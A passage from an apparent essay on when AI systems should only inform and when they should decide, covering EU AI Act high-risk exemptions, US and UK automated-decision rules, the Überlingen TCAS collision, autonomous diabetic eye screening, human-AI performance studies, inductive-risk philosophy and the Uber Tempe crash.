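|---|---|---|
| Visa applications | Scans documents, files them in fixed folders and marks exact duplicates | Labels documents "useful" or "less useful", hides some, or assesses credibility |
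| Public benefits | Shows the official the relevant laws and internal guidelines | Evaluates the applicant's case or recommends a result |
| School admissions | Sorts applications by the grade applied for | Evaluates which applicants are suitable |
| Checks on past recruitment decisions | Finds departures from earlier patterns | Evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters |

The visa example shows how small the difference can be. An officer who sees a document labelled "less useful" can still read it, and the label is not a recommendation about the visa. But an officer with 60 files to finish by the evening will probably read the other documents first and may never get to that one.

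This approach can still miss some large effects. The Act lists searching as a preparatory task. Suppose that search software fails to find the one medical report in an asylum seeker's file that supports the claim. The software has not ranked, evaluated or recommended anything, but its mistake could settle the case. The Commission would presumably reply that the exemption covers only tasks with very little impact on the assessment that follows. Most searches do have very little impact, but a failed search may not, and the developer has to classify the software before knowing whether a search will fail.

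### Added humans and divided systems

Under the European Commission's draft, a human's involvement does not change a system's purpose, so it does not affect whether the system falls within the listed uses. It can help only to show that the system's task is procedural, preparatory or an improvement to finished work. If human approval turned a deciding system into an informing one, a developer could avoid the high-risk rules by requiring someone to click a button. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would be strange if providing it were enough to take a system out of that category.

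Another way around the rules would be to divide a system into harmless-looking parts. For example, hiring software could consist of three programs. One turns CVs into a table, another compares the table with the job description, and the last puts ten names at the top of a recruiter's screen. The first program alone might be exempt because it performs only a narrow procedural task. But if the programs' joint output materially influences decisions about individuals, the Commission would assess all three as one system, and the first program would lose its exemption. The same applies to AI agents that work together through linked actions.

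A procedural or preparatory program can keep its exemption if it is separable from the high-risk system and does not feed or structure outputs that materially influence the individual case. A program that turned CVs into a table only for the company's archive would probably qualify. The Commission's approach is almost the opposite of treating each stage of automation separately. Separate treatment is useful for finding out which part of a system went wrong, but the Commission's approach seems better for deciding which safeguards the whole system needs, since the applicant experiences only the combined result.

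### Intended purpose and actual use

The AI Act partly answers the objection that a company can't control its clients. It classifies a system by the developer's intended use, as described in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. Software sold for ranking job applicants is therefore high-risk even if a particular employer ignores the rankings. Under the SCHUFA test, those ignored rankings would probably not be decisions.

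The European Commission says that writing "not for hiring" in the terms of service is not enough to exclude that use if the developer's examples or marketing promote it. An employer that changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose AI system to ranking applicants can also take on the developer's duties.

The developer still judges for itself whether it qualifies for an exemption, so the company with the most to gain from calling a system's influence small is the first to assess it. The developer has to document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can ask for the assessment, reclassify the system, and impose penalties if they find that the developer misclassified it to avoid the rules. The Commission had proposed dropping the registration duty, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, kept it in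 a simpler form. That seems sensible, because authorities can hardly check an exemption they don't know about.

None of the four exemptions applies to systems that are high-risk because of product safety law. If the ward's sepsis software is a medical device that an outside body must check before sale, it counts as high-risk even if it only prepares information for doctors.

### When the rules apply

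The high-risk rules are not yet in force. The amended Act applies them to the listed uses from December 2, 2027, and to products and their safety components from August 2, 2028. The EU postponed these dates from August 2026 and August 2027, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. Systems put on the market before the rules start are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but developers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless.

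The Commission's guidelines are also still a draft. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026), the consultation on them closed in July, and the Commission said it would adopt the final version by the end of 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), dated November 24, does not report a final version. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The court read "decision" broadly in the SCHUFA case, which suggests that it may be sympathetic to the Commission's narrow reading of the exemptions, but it was interpreting a different law.

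### Laws that look at the human instead

Under other laws, whether a decision counts as automated depends on what the person did with the output. The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but it has since rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The government can also make regulations specifying what counts as meaningful.

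The Act is more permissive than the EU's rule in another way. It still generally restricts significant automated decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. Organisations can usually make such decisions with other data if they tell people about them and let them respond, contest the result and have a human intervene.

If a clerk at a British bank refuses everyone below a cut-off credit score without looking at anything else, the clerk's involvement is probably not meaningful, so the bank has made an automated decision. This puts the duties on the bank, which is who the applicant dealt with. But the bank may not know how the credit agency calculated the score, and this gap worried the EU court. British courts may take the SCHUFA ruling into account but don't have to follow it, because it came after the UK left the EU.

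California's privacy agency adopted a more detailed test in 2025. Its rules cover technology that fully or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and health care. A company's technology falls outside this category if a person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Companies already using technology covered by the rules have until January 1, 2027, to comply.

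A Californian employer might use software to score job applicants. Its recruiter understands the scores, reads every application and can overrule the software, but agrees with it 99 times out of 100. The rules would not cover this employer, even though the scores may have shaped nearly every result. They would probably cover the employer if the recruiter did the same work but needed a manager's permission to depart from the score. An earlier draft would have covered both cases because it included technology whose output was a key factor in a human's decision, but the agency removed that part.

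One advantage of the Californian test is that a company can arrange to meet it. The company can train its recruiters, give them time and put their authority in writing, but it can't easily know in advance how often they will agree with the software. The test is also more demanding than the American exemption for medical software, which depends on whether a doctor is able to review the basis for a recommendation, not on whether the doctor does. But a recruiter can read every application and still be led by the software's score. The applicant then gets none of the protections in the rules, and only a study of such reviews could show whether the recruiter's review made any difference.

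Colorado has stayed closer to the view that a system should be judged by its effect. Its 2024 AI law covered systems that made a consequential decision, such as one about a job or a loan, or were a "substantial factor" in making it. A prediction or recommendation could be a substantial factor if it helped someone make the decision and could change the result. The state postponed that law and then replaced it in 2026 with a narrower one. The new law, due to take effect in January 2027, covers automated technology that materially influences a consequential decision. It would probably cover the careful recruiter's employer, since a score can materially influence someone who has read the whole application.

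## The view that machines should decide where they do it better

Most of the laws above treat a person's involvement as a safeguard, but some engineers, doctors and safety regulators think it can do harm. If a machine makes better decisions than the person supervising it, letting that person overrule it can make results worse, and the person may be blamed for decisions they had no real means of judging. On this view, people should leave such decisions to the machine, but still choose which cases it handles, decide how to weigh one kind of error against another, and audit its results.

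The argument holds even when people are careful. Suppose software picks the right treatment for 95 of 100 patients. A doctor reviews every choice and corrects three of the five mistakes, but also wrongly changes six of the 95 right choices. Eight patients now get the wrong treatment instead of five. Review helps only if it removes more errors than it adds, which is hard when nearly every choice is already right.

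### Traffic advisories and resolution advisories

Airliners carry a collision avoidance system, usually called TCAS, that works independently of air traffic controllers. It exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and estimates how soon each one will come closest. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an accident study by the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes the system's two kinds of warning.

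At high altitude, a traffic advisory comes about 48 seconds before closest approach. A voice calls "traffic, traffic" and the other aircraft turns amber on the display. This advisory only gives information, and the crew should look for the other aircraft and get ready. A resolution advisory follows about 35 seconds before closest approach and instructs the crew to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. If both aircraft carry the system, their computers coordinate so that one crew climbs while the other descends.

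Pilots must not manoeuvre in response to a traffic advisory. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), from the organisation that coordinates European air traffic, explains that the display can be wrong about the other aircraft's direction by up to 30 degrees and doesn't show what its crew intends to do. This is almost the reverse of the view that machines should inform and people should choose, because the information pilots have isn't good enough for them to choose a manoeuvre.

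### The Überlingen collision

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner with 69 people aboard and a Boeing 757 cargo plane with two pilots were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was handling both planes and a delayed flight, which he had to follow at a second workstation. His colleague had gone to rest, a practice that management had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict alert and the main telephone lines. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger on radar but couldn't get through to Zurich.

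The Zurich controller told the Tupolev to descend 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, when the Tupolev had already started down, TCAS instructed it to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the instruction to climb, and the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who didn't know about the TCAS instructions, repeated his own. The Boeing's captain followed TCAS and also descended. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on the two planes died.

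*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation agency BFU, gave two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew kept descending against the TCAS advisory. The investigators also blamed the rules, which were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual gave the controller priority in avoiding collisions, while the Boeing's operator had trained its pilots to follow TCAS. In a letter to governments in August 2002, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, pointed out that under its 1997 training guidance, pilots should follow the advisory when it contradicts the controller.

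The aircraft would probably have stayed apart if both crews had followed the same authority, whether TCAS or the controller. The FAA concludes that they would not have collided if both crews had obeyed TCAS. If the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet, as the controller expected, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. So the accident shows that two crews need a single authority, but it does not by itself show that the authority should be a machine.

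The case for following the collision avoidance system (TCAS) over the controller depends on the information available to each when there is only half a minute to act and no time to discuss a disagreement. The FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024) notes that controllers may have older altitude data than the system, may not be in contact with the other aircraft, and don't know about an advisory unless the crew reports it. In January 2001, almost a year and a half before the Überlingen accident, a controller in Japan mixed up two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. Its crew obeyed him instead of TCAS, while the other aircraft descended on its own advisory. The 747's crew avoided a collision with a last-moment dive that seriously injured nine people.

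### Why pilots must follow the system

ICAO strengthened its rules from November 2003. The version in British law, UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow a resolution advisory even if a controller says otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must stop trying to change the aircraft's path and is no longer responsible for separating it from the other aircraft. American guidance adds that a crew that disregards an advisory effectively takes on that responsibility. This arrangement is much clearer than one in which a person nominally approves whatever the machine proposes.

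One objection to this view is that a machine can fail in rare cases its designers didn't foresee, and a person who must obey it will then follow it into an accident. TCAS, for example, can misread the altitudes of two military aircraft flying close together and issue an advisory against a threat that isn't there. But pilots can't recognise a false advisory in time, so if they were generally allowed to disobey, they would mostly disobey correct ones. EUROCONTROL cites an estimate, based on models rather than real traffic, that the system's logic cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 20, counting the collisions it would cause.

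The rules cover some exceptions by giving priority over TCAS to warnings that the aircraft is about to stall or hit the ground. But jamming of satellite navigation can set off a false ground warning at cruising height, which then suppresses any collision advisory. Engineers can inspect TCAS's written logic for such problems. With a system that has learned from examples, it is much harder to list the situations its training data left out, so the objection about rare cases is stronger for these systems.

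Pilots also still disobey TCAS advisories. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used a year of European radar data to examine 1,176 advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. Pilots failed to follow a substantial number correctly, and in the worst categories only about a third of responses were correct. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020), an article on the study's first edition, reported that after eight seconds 38% of aircraft were doing what the advisory required and 34% were moving the opposite way. After 12 seconds, the figures were 55% and 18%.

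The eight-second figures understate how well pilots responded. A pilot has five seconds to react, and a level aircraft then needs about three more to reach the usual rate of descent, so even a textbook response narrowly fails the eight-second test. The later edition added a method that allows for this, but many responses were still incorrect. About two-thirds of the advisories were only instructions to level off, often issued while the aircraft were still properly separated, and some pilots may have thought these unnecessary. But when pilots followed advisories correctly, the aircraft generally passed farther apart vertically.

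One response is to automate the pilot's last step as well. *SPR for automatic responses to ACAS RAs*, from the European air traffic research programme SESAR, proposed connecting TCAS to the autopilot because pilots often don't respond as the system expects. Every Airbus A350 and A380 can already fly an advisory this way while the crew monitors it. The aircraft then follows the advisory by default, but the pilot can still disconnect the autopilot.

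Collision avoidance is an unusually favourable case for letting a machine decide. Everyone on both aircraft wants the same thing, there are few options, and success depends on the two crews making opposite manoeuvres at the same time. A choice of cancer treatment has none of these features, and the doctor and patient usually have days to discuss it.

### Autonomous screening for diabetic eye disease

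Screening for diabetic eye disease is a slower example from medicine. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye and eventually cause blindness. Early treatment can prevent much of this, but many people with diabetes miss their regular eye exams. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that screens for the damage without a specialist. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph both eyes. If the software detects more than mild disease, it refers the patient to an eye doctor. Otherwise it recommends another test in a year, unless the photographs are too poor to use, in which case it rejects them.

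Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) described the trial behind the authorisation in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known history of the eye disease at ten primary care sites. Staff with no experience of eye photography operated the system after brief training. Certified photographers also took more detailed images, which specialists at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded without seeing the software's results.

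Among the 819 people with complete results, the software detected 87.2% of those with more than mild disease, against a target of 85%, and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it, against a target of 82.5%. It met the first target narrowly, and the 95% confidence interval (81.8% to 91.2%) extended below that target. At these rates, if 100 people in a group of 1,000 had more than mild disease, the software would detect about 87 of them, miss about 13, and refer about 84 people without it.

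A specialist examines everyone the software refers and can correct a false alarm, but nobody checks the patients it clears. A missed case may therefore go unnoticed until the next test, which may be a year away. The software's output only describes a patient's eyes, but it determines whether the patient sees a specialist.

The trial compared the software with expert grading of better images. It didn't test whether patients kept more of their sight, or whether the software did better than the eye exams they would otherwise have had. For many patients, the alternative is no exam. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf et al., 2024) reports a small randomised trial in which every young person offered the software on the spot completed an exam within six months, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye doctor in the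 usual way. Requiring a specialist to approve each result would remove much of this advantage, because the clinic would have to wait for the approval.

### Liability for the company that decides

The software's makers accept that more responsibility should come with more autonomy. Abràmoff, the eye doctor who founded the company, argued with Tobey and Char in *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI* (2020) that the creator of an autonomous system should be liable for harm its output causes when a clinic uses it properly and for its authorised purpose. If the software only assists a specialist, the specialist can judge its output and stays liable. But a family doctor who can't read a photograph of the retina can't tell when the software is wrong, so it would be unfair to hold that doctor liable for the diagnosis. The American Medical Association took a similar position in 2019.

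The argument is convincing about the family doctor, and the promise gives the company a financial reason to find and fix errors. The company also benefits because clinics are more likely to buy software that doesn't expose them to lawsuits. But the promise covers less than it might seem to. If the clinic uses the software on someone outside the authorised group, or nobody arranges the appointment after a referral, the company can say that its system worked. A patient whose disease the software missed may not lose any sight for years, and would then have to show that an earlier diagnosis would have helped. How to divide the blame in such cases depends on wider theories of responsibility.

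Patients may also want to contest a result. This is fairly easy in eye screening, because a specialist can look at the saved photographs again. It is harder when the person can't find out what led to the result, as in the SCHUFA case. An organisation that lets a machine decide should therefore keep the evidence and provide a real appeal, and subtract the cost of both from the saving.

Some people would object even if the machine were more accurate and the appeal worked well, because they think people have a moral claim to be judged by another person. That claim seems weak when the task is reading a photograph of the retina, where the patient mostly wants the right answer, and much stronger at a parole hearing, where the prisoner may want someone to hear an apology. Even in eye screening, though, the people who designed and authorised the software chose how many needless referrals to accept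 to avoid one missed case, and the patient had no part in that choice.

### When people and AI do worse together

Experiments can partly answer whether people improve a machine's choices. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. It compared the combination with whichever of the two did better alone.

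On average the combination did worse, by 0.23 on a scale that divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of results. By convention that is a small effect. Help from AI usually improved people's results, and the combination did much better on average than people alone, by 0.64 on the same scale. However, adding people to an AI often didn't improve its results.

Adding AI produced a gain of 0.46 when people were better alone, but adding people produced a loss of 0.54 when the AI was better alone. A likely explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the AI is wrong, while people who are worse than the AI overrule it at the wrong times.

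The type of task also mattered. In decision tasks, such as classifying an image or predicting whether someone will commit another crime, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.27. In creative tasks, such as writing, they did better by 0.19. However, only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks, and the gain could have been due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. One possible reason is that a writer can use one paragraph from the AI and rewrite the next, while someone choosing between two diagnoses can only accept the AI's answer or replace it.

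These results support the view that machines should sometimes decide, but they don't show that organisations should remove people wherever AI scores higher. In more than 95% of the arrangements studied, the AI gave its output and a person made the final choice. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about other arrangements, such as letting AI settle easy cases and sending hard ones to a person. They also mostly measured average performance on typical cases. A doctor who slightly lowers average accuracy but prevents one disaster in 10,000 cases would appear to make decisions worse in an experiment with 200 cases.

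### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women, software scored each woman's scan for risk. It sent most scans to one radiologist instead of the usual two, sent the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Lancet* that cancers appearing between screenings, which include those that screening missed, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 per 1,000 with standard screening. This showed that the software was not meaningfully worse, and it cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. The software decided how much human attention each scan received, but a radiologist still read every one.

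The gap between AI alone and people using it was wider in a study of chatbots. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. When given the descriptions directly, three chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people using whatever other sources they liked.

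The chatbots working alone had received a complete written description of the problem, so this is a weaker case for letting the chatbot decide than it looks. The people often left out important details, and a chatbot that made the final decision would still have to get those details from them. Newer models have surpassed those in the study, which included GPT-4o, and may be better at asking for missing details. To test this, researchers would have to let the newer models question real patients and compare the models' decisions with the patients' own.

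Recent studies of creative work often don't compare people using AI with AI working alone. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) had 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble develop product ideas. People working alone with AI produced ideas about as good as those of two-person teams without it. But the study had no AI-only group, so it can't show whether the people improved on what the AI would have produced by itself.

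Handing decisions to machines could be hard to reverse if people lose the skill to make them. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had started using AI to find bowel growths that can become cancer. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain some of the drop. If the loss of skill is real, a hospital that stopped using the AI would find these growths in fewer patients than it did before introducing it.

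Pilots have a similar problem with TCAS. In the European radar data, a resolution advisory occurred about once every 6,567 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one roughly every eight years. Airlines can make up for this with simulator training, which the German investigators recommended after Überlingen. Eye screening in a family doctor's clinic carries less of this risk, because the staff there never learned to read photographs of the retina.

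## Whether estimating can be separated from choosing

The eye-screening software's output describes an eye, but it also reflects its designers' judgment about how to weigh missed cases against needless referrals. If every output contains a judgment like this, no system purely informs, and the difference between informing and deciding is at most a matter of degree. Philosophers of science argued in the 1950s about the same problem as it applies to scientists.

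### Rudner and Jeffrey

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, started from the premise that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner compared the hypothesis that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Most people would demand more evidence about the drug, because a mistake could kill someone. On this argument, when hospital software displays the word "sepsis", it both describes the patient and applies someone's judgment about how much evidence is enough to display it.

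The natural reply is that a scientist can report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide whether to accept it. Rudner anticipated this reply and argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 30% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 30%, and that accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgment.

Three years later, Jeffrey's *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) defended the reply anyway. Suppose tests make it very probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A doctor who wants to inoculate a child needs to be surer of this than a vet who wants to inoculate a monkey. A scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis once, for everyone, can't serve them both, because the standard needed for the child is too strict for the monkey. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should either give both of them the same probability or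 make a separate decision for each use. The problem is worse for scientific laws, which bear on so many choices that the harm from a mistake about one can't be given a single value.

Jeffrey answered the point about accepting a probability by saying that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He admitted that this was one of the most serious difficulties for his view, which needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence supports a probability. He also admitted that his view doesn't resemble ordinary science. Physics textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws, without giving their probability.

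Jeffrey seems right that a person can be 30% confident of rain without first accepting a further claim about that confidence. Rudner still has a point about published numbers, because someone has to decide when a figure is good enough to publish. But much less depends on that decision than on the decision to give a yes-or-no answer. If software reports a 30% chance of sepsis when the evidence supports 28%, the mistake affects only doctors who would start treatment somewhere between those two figures, whereas a report of "no sepsis" can affect every doctor who reads it.

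### Judgments inside the data

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) argued that both men looked for value judgments too late in the process. Scientists also risk error when they choose a method, record their data and interpret the results. She thinks that if a mistake at any of these steps could harm people, scientists should consider that harm when they make the choice.

Her main example is a 1978 study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Researchers gave rats different doses for two years and examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next 14 years, three other groups examined the same slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had cancer. Calling a doubtful slide a tumour makes dioxin look more dangerous and could lead to needless regulation, while calling it healthy could leave people exposed. Douglas notes in a later chapter, *Rejecting the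 Ideal of Value-Free Science*, that an industry-sponsored review of the slides helped weaken water standards in Maine.

A scientist could try to avoid these judgments by recording each doubtful slide as, for example, 60% likely to show a tumour, and carrying that uncertainty through to the final result. Douglas replies that scientists often don't know their error rates. Studies of disease often take causes of death from death certificates, but nobody knows how often the certificates are wrong about some rare cancers. She also repeats Rudner's argument that estimating the uncertainty requires another value judgment. She says his critics never addressed this argument, but Jeffrey did address it briefly.

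The practical objection is the stronger one, and it applies to AI that learns from human labels. If the pathologists who labelled the training slides called every doubtful one a tumour, the software will give higher probabilities of cancer than if they had called those slides healthy. A doctor who sees "40%" can't tell that the pathologists' caution raised the number.

Douglas thinks that values affect only how much evidence is enough, given what would happen if the conclusion were wrong. They cannot stand in for evidence, so a company's wish for its chemical to be safe is no reason to believe that it is.

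Philosophers still disagree about how much the argument proves. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics of Rudner's version but argues that scientists who advise governments can't avoid value judgments in practice. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, argue that research involves some trade-offs that no formal method can resolve. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies the argument to tests of machine learning, discussing a challenge in which models scored poorly at predicting people's life outcomes. Wrongly concluding that such outcomes are hard to predict could make social policy less effective, and the opposite mistake could lead governments to waste money on algorithms.

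These arguments show that a probability involves value judgments, but it may involve fewer than a label does. A doctor who receives a probability still has to make most of the choice.

### The braking threshold

The cost of reporting a label can be calculated. Suppose a system must choose whether to act on something that is present with probability p. A false positive, which means acting when it is absent, costs C_FP. A false negative, which means failing to act when it is present, costs C_FN. Correct choices cost nothing. The expected cost of acting is then (1 − p) × C_FP, and the expected cost of not acting is p × C_FN. Acting is cheaper when

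p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) uses this rule to choose whether a donated kidney should stay in the usual sequence of offers. In its main results, wrongly taking a kidney out of the sequence counts as half as bad as wrongly keeping it in, so the kidney stays only if the probability that it belongs there is at least two-thirds.

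Suppose a car's cameras detect a shape that may be a pedestrian stepping into the road. If the harm of a needless stop is set at 1 and the harm of hitting a pedestrian at 999, the car should brake when the probability of a pedestrian is above 1/(1 + 999), or 0.001. It should therefore brake even if that probability is only 1 in 500.

Suppose a self-driving car's perception module, the software that turns camera images into a list of objects, reports "pedestrian" only when the probability is above 0.5. The planner, which chooses how to drive, then gets no warning about less likely pedestrians. In 1,000 situations where the probability is 0.02, the car will meet 20 pedestrians and brake for none of them. If hitting a pedestrian counts as 999 times as bad as a needless stop, the total harm is 20 × 999, or 19,980. Braking every time would have caused 980 needless stops, for a total of 980. The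 module only describes the road, but whoever set its cut-off at 0.5 has already chosen not to brake in these cases, and has in effect treated a needless stop and hitting someone as equally bad.

Lowering the cut-off to 0.001 would fix this choice but not others. The car might also be able to slow down without stopping. Suppose the loss from slowing down is 0.1 if nobody is there and 100 if somebody is, because the car might still hit them, though less hard. The car should then slow down when the probability exceeds about 0.0001 and stop when it exceeds about 0.009. A single label can't guide both choices, just as a single verdict on the vaccine couldn't suit both the doctor and the vet.

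Reporting the probability solves this only if the probability is accurate. The planner's decision depends on whether the chance of a pedestrian is 1 in 500 or 1 in 5,000, and engineers need many thousands of examples to check that the module can distinguish the two. The harm assigned to each error is also debatable. A sudden stop can cause a rear-end crash, and if its harm is rated 10 instead of 1, the threshold for stopping rises to about 0.01.

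Humpherys and Jones (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Risk*, give a medical example with invented numbers. Software assesses a patient with chest pain and finds a 52% chance of acid reflux, an 18% chance of muscle pain, and a 30% chance of one of three dangerous conditions. If it reports only "reflux", the patient appears to have a 0.1% risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days, which is the risk for people who do have reflux. Weighting each condition's risk by its probability gives 5.6%. A tear in the aorta, the body's main artery, accounts for 2 percentage points of that, although its probability is 4%.

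Probabilities also depend on which patients the software learned from. In another of their examples, software gives a breast scan a 70% chance of belonging to the lower of two risk categories. The software learned from scans at a site where 90% of such scans belong to that category. At a clinic where only 60% do, the right figure for the same scan is 28%. Choosing the right comparison group takes judgment, but this judgment is about facts and doesn't depend on how bad each mistake would be.

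Experiments suggest that estimating first and weighing the consequences afterwards can also produce better choices. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, trained software to find pneumonia in chest X-rays, on the assumption that pneumonia cases should count 99 times as much as others. They trained one version with these weights and another without them, and adjusted the second version's predictions after training. The second version did better at every stage of training, even though they scored both with the 99-to-1 weights. They found a similar result with a standard collection of everyday images.

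They attribute this to the heavy weights, which push all the predictions towards pneumonia, so the software gains less from learning to tell the uncertain cases apart. This is a good practical reason to estimate first and apply the weights later. It doesn't answer Douglas, because people still chose the categories and labels that both versions learned from.

### Belief states and the separation principle

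Engineers can pass uncertainty to a planner in a more general form called a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible state of the world based on all the machine's sensor readings and actions so far. For the shape by the road, it might assign 2% to a pedestrian crossing, 8% to a pedestrian standing still and 90% to a signpost.

The software predicts how each possibility would develop over the next moment. It then compares these predictions with the new sensor reading and raises the probability of whichever fits best. If the reading is ten times as likely with a crossing pedestrian as with either alternative, the probability of a crossing pedestrian rises from 2% to about 17%. The planner compares the expected loss of each possible action across the whole belief state.

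For some problems, engineers can design the estimator and the planner completely separately without losing anything. This result, the separation principle, applies when the system is linear, the costs are quadratic and the noise is Gaussian, meaning that random errors follow a bell curve. In symbols:

- The state x changes according to xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + wₜ, where u is the control and w is random disturbance.
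- The sensors record yₜ = Cxₜ + vₜ, where v is measurement noise.
- The cost adds up squared errors in the state and squared amounts of control.

The best control is uₜ = −Kₜx̂ₜ, where x̂ₜ is the average of the belief state. Engineers can calculate Kₜ from the costs, A and B, as if they knew the state exactly. They can build the estimator, called a Kalman filter, without knowing the costs.

A single steering correction shows why this works. Suppose the estimate of a car's distance from the centre of its lane has mean m and variance s, and steering moves the car by u. If the penalty is the square of the remaining distance plus r times the square of u, the expected penalty is (m + u)² + s + ru², and the best correction is u = −m/(1 + r). The uncertainty s raises the expected penalty but doesn't affect the best correction.

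A possible pedestrian doesn't fit these conditions. If a person is equally likely to be on the left or the right kerb, their average position is the middle of the road, where they certainly aren't. The planner therefore needs the whole belief state, not just the average. The estimator could still compute that belief state without information about the costs.

Separation fails more seriously when actions also bring information. Suppose a parked van hides part of the pavement, and there is a 1 in 2,000 chance that a child is about to step out from behind it. With the same costs as before, carrying on has an expected cost of about 0.5 and stopping has one of about 1, so the car should carry on. But suppose the car could also move over slightly, at a cost of 0.05, and that this would help only by giving the cameras a clear view in time for the car to brake. The expected cost of moving over is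 about 0.05, so it is the best choice.

In the lane example, steering doesn't affect how accurately the sensors measure the car's position, so the planner can ignore future uncertainty. In the van example, future uncertainty depends on what the car does. The estimator can still turn images into probabilities without knowing how bad each outcome would be, but the choice of which images to collect depends on that. The same is true in a hospital, where software that estimates the risk of sepsis relies on blood tests that someone chose to order. If an AI system only answered questions, as some people have proposed for safety, someone else would have to choose what to find out.

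### The Tempe crash

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how a label can spoil the prediction a planner needs. At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which reconstructed the system's records, the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph.

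| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
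| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. A single position doesn't show which way something is moving, so the software usually predicted that the object would stay still. When a classification lasted long enough for the software to record several new positions, it combined them with a typical goal for that kind of object, which for a vehicle or a bicycle was to follow its lane. The sensors had tracked the woman moving steadily across the road for several seconds, but the software never predicted that she would keep crossing.

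The software never classified her as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The designers had chosen which possibilities the software would consider before the car took any measurements.

A correct prediction even 2.5 seconds before impact might have been enough. The system limited how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits, a rough calculation suggests that the car needed a little over 40 metres to stop. At the speed it was travelling, it covered that distance in about two seconds.

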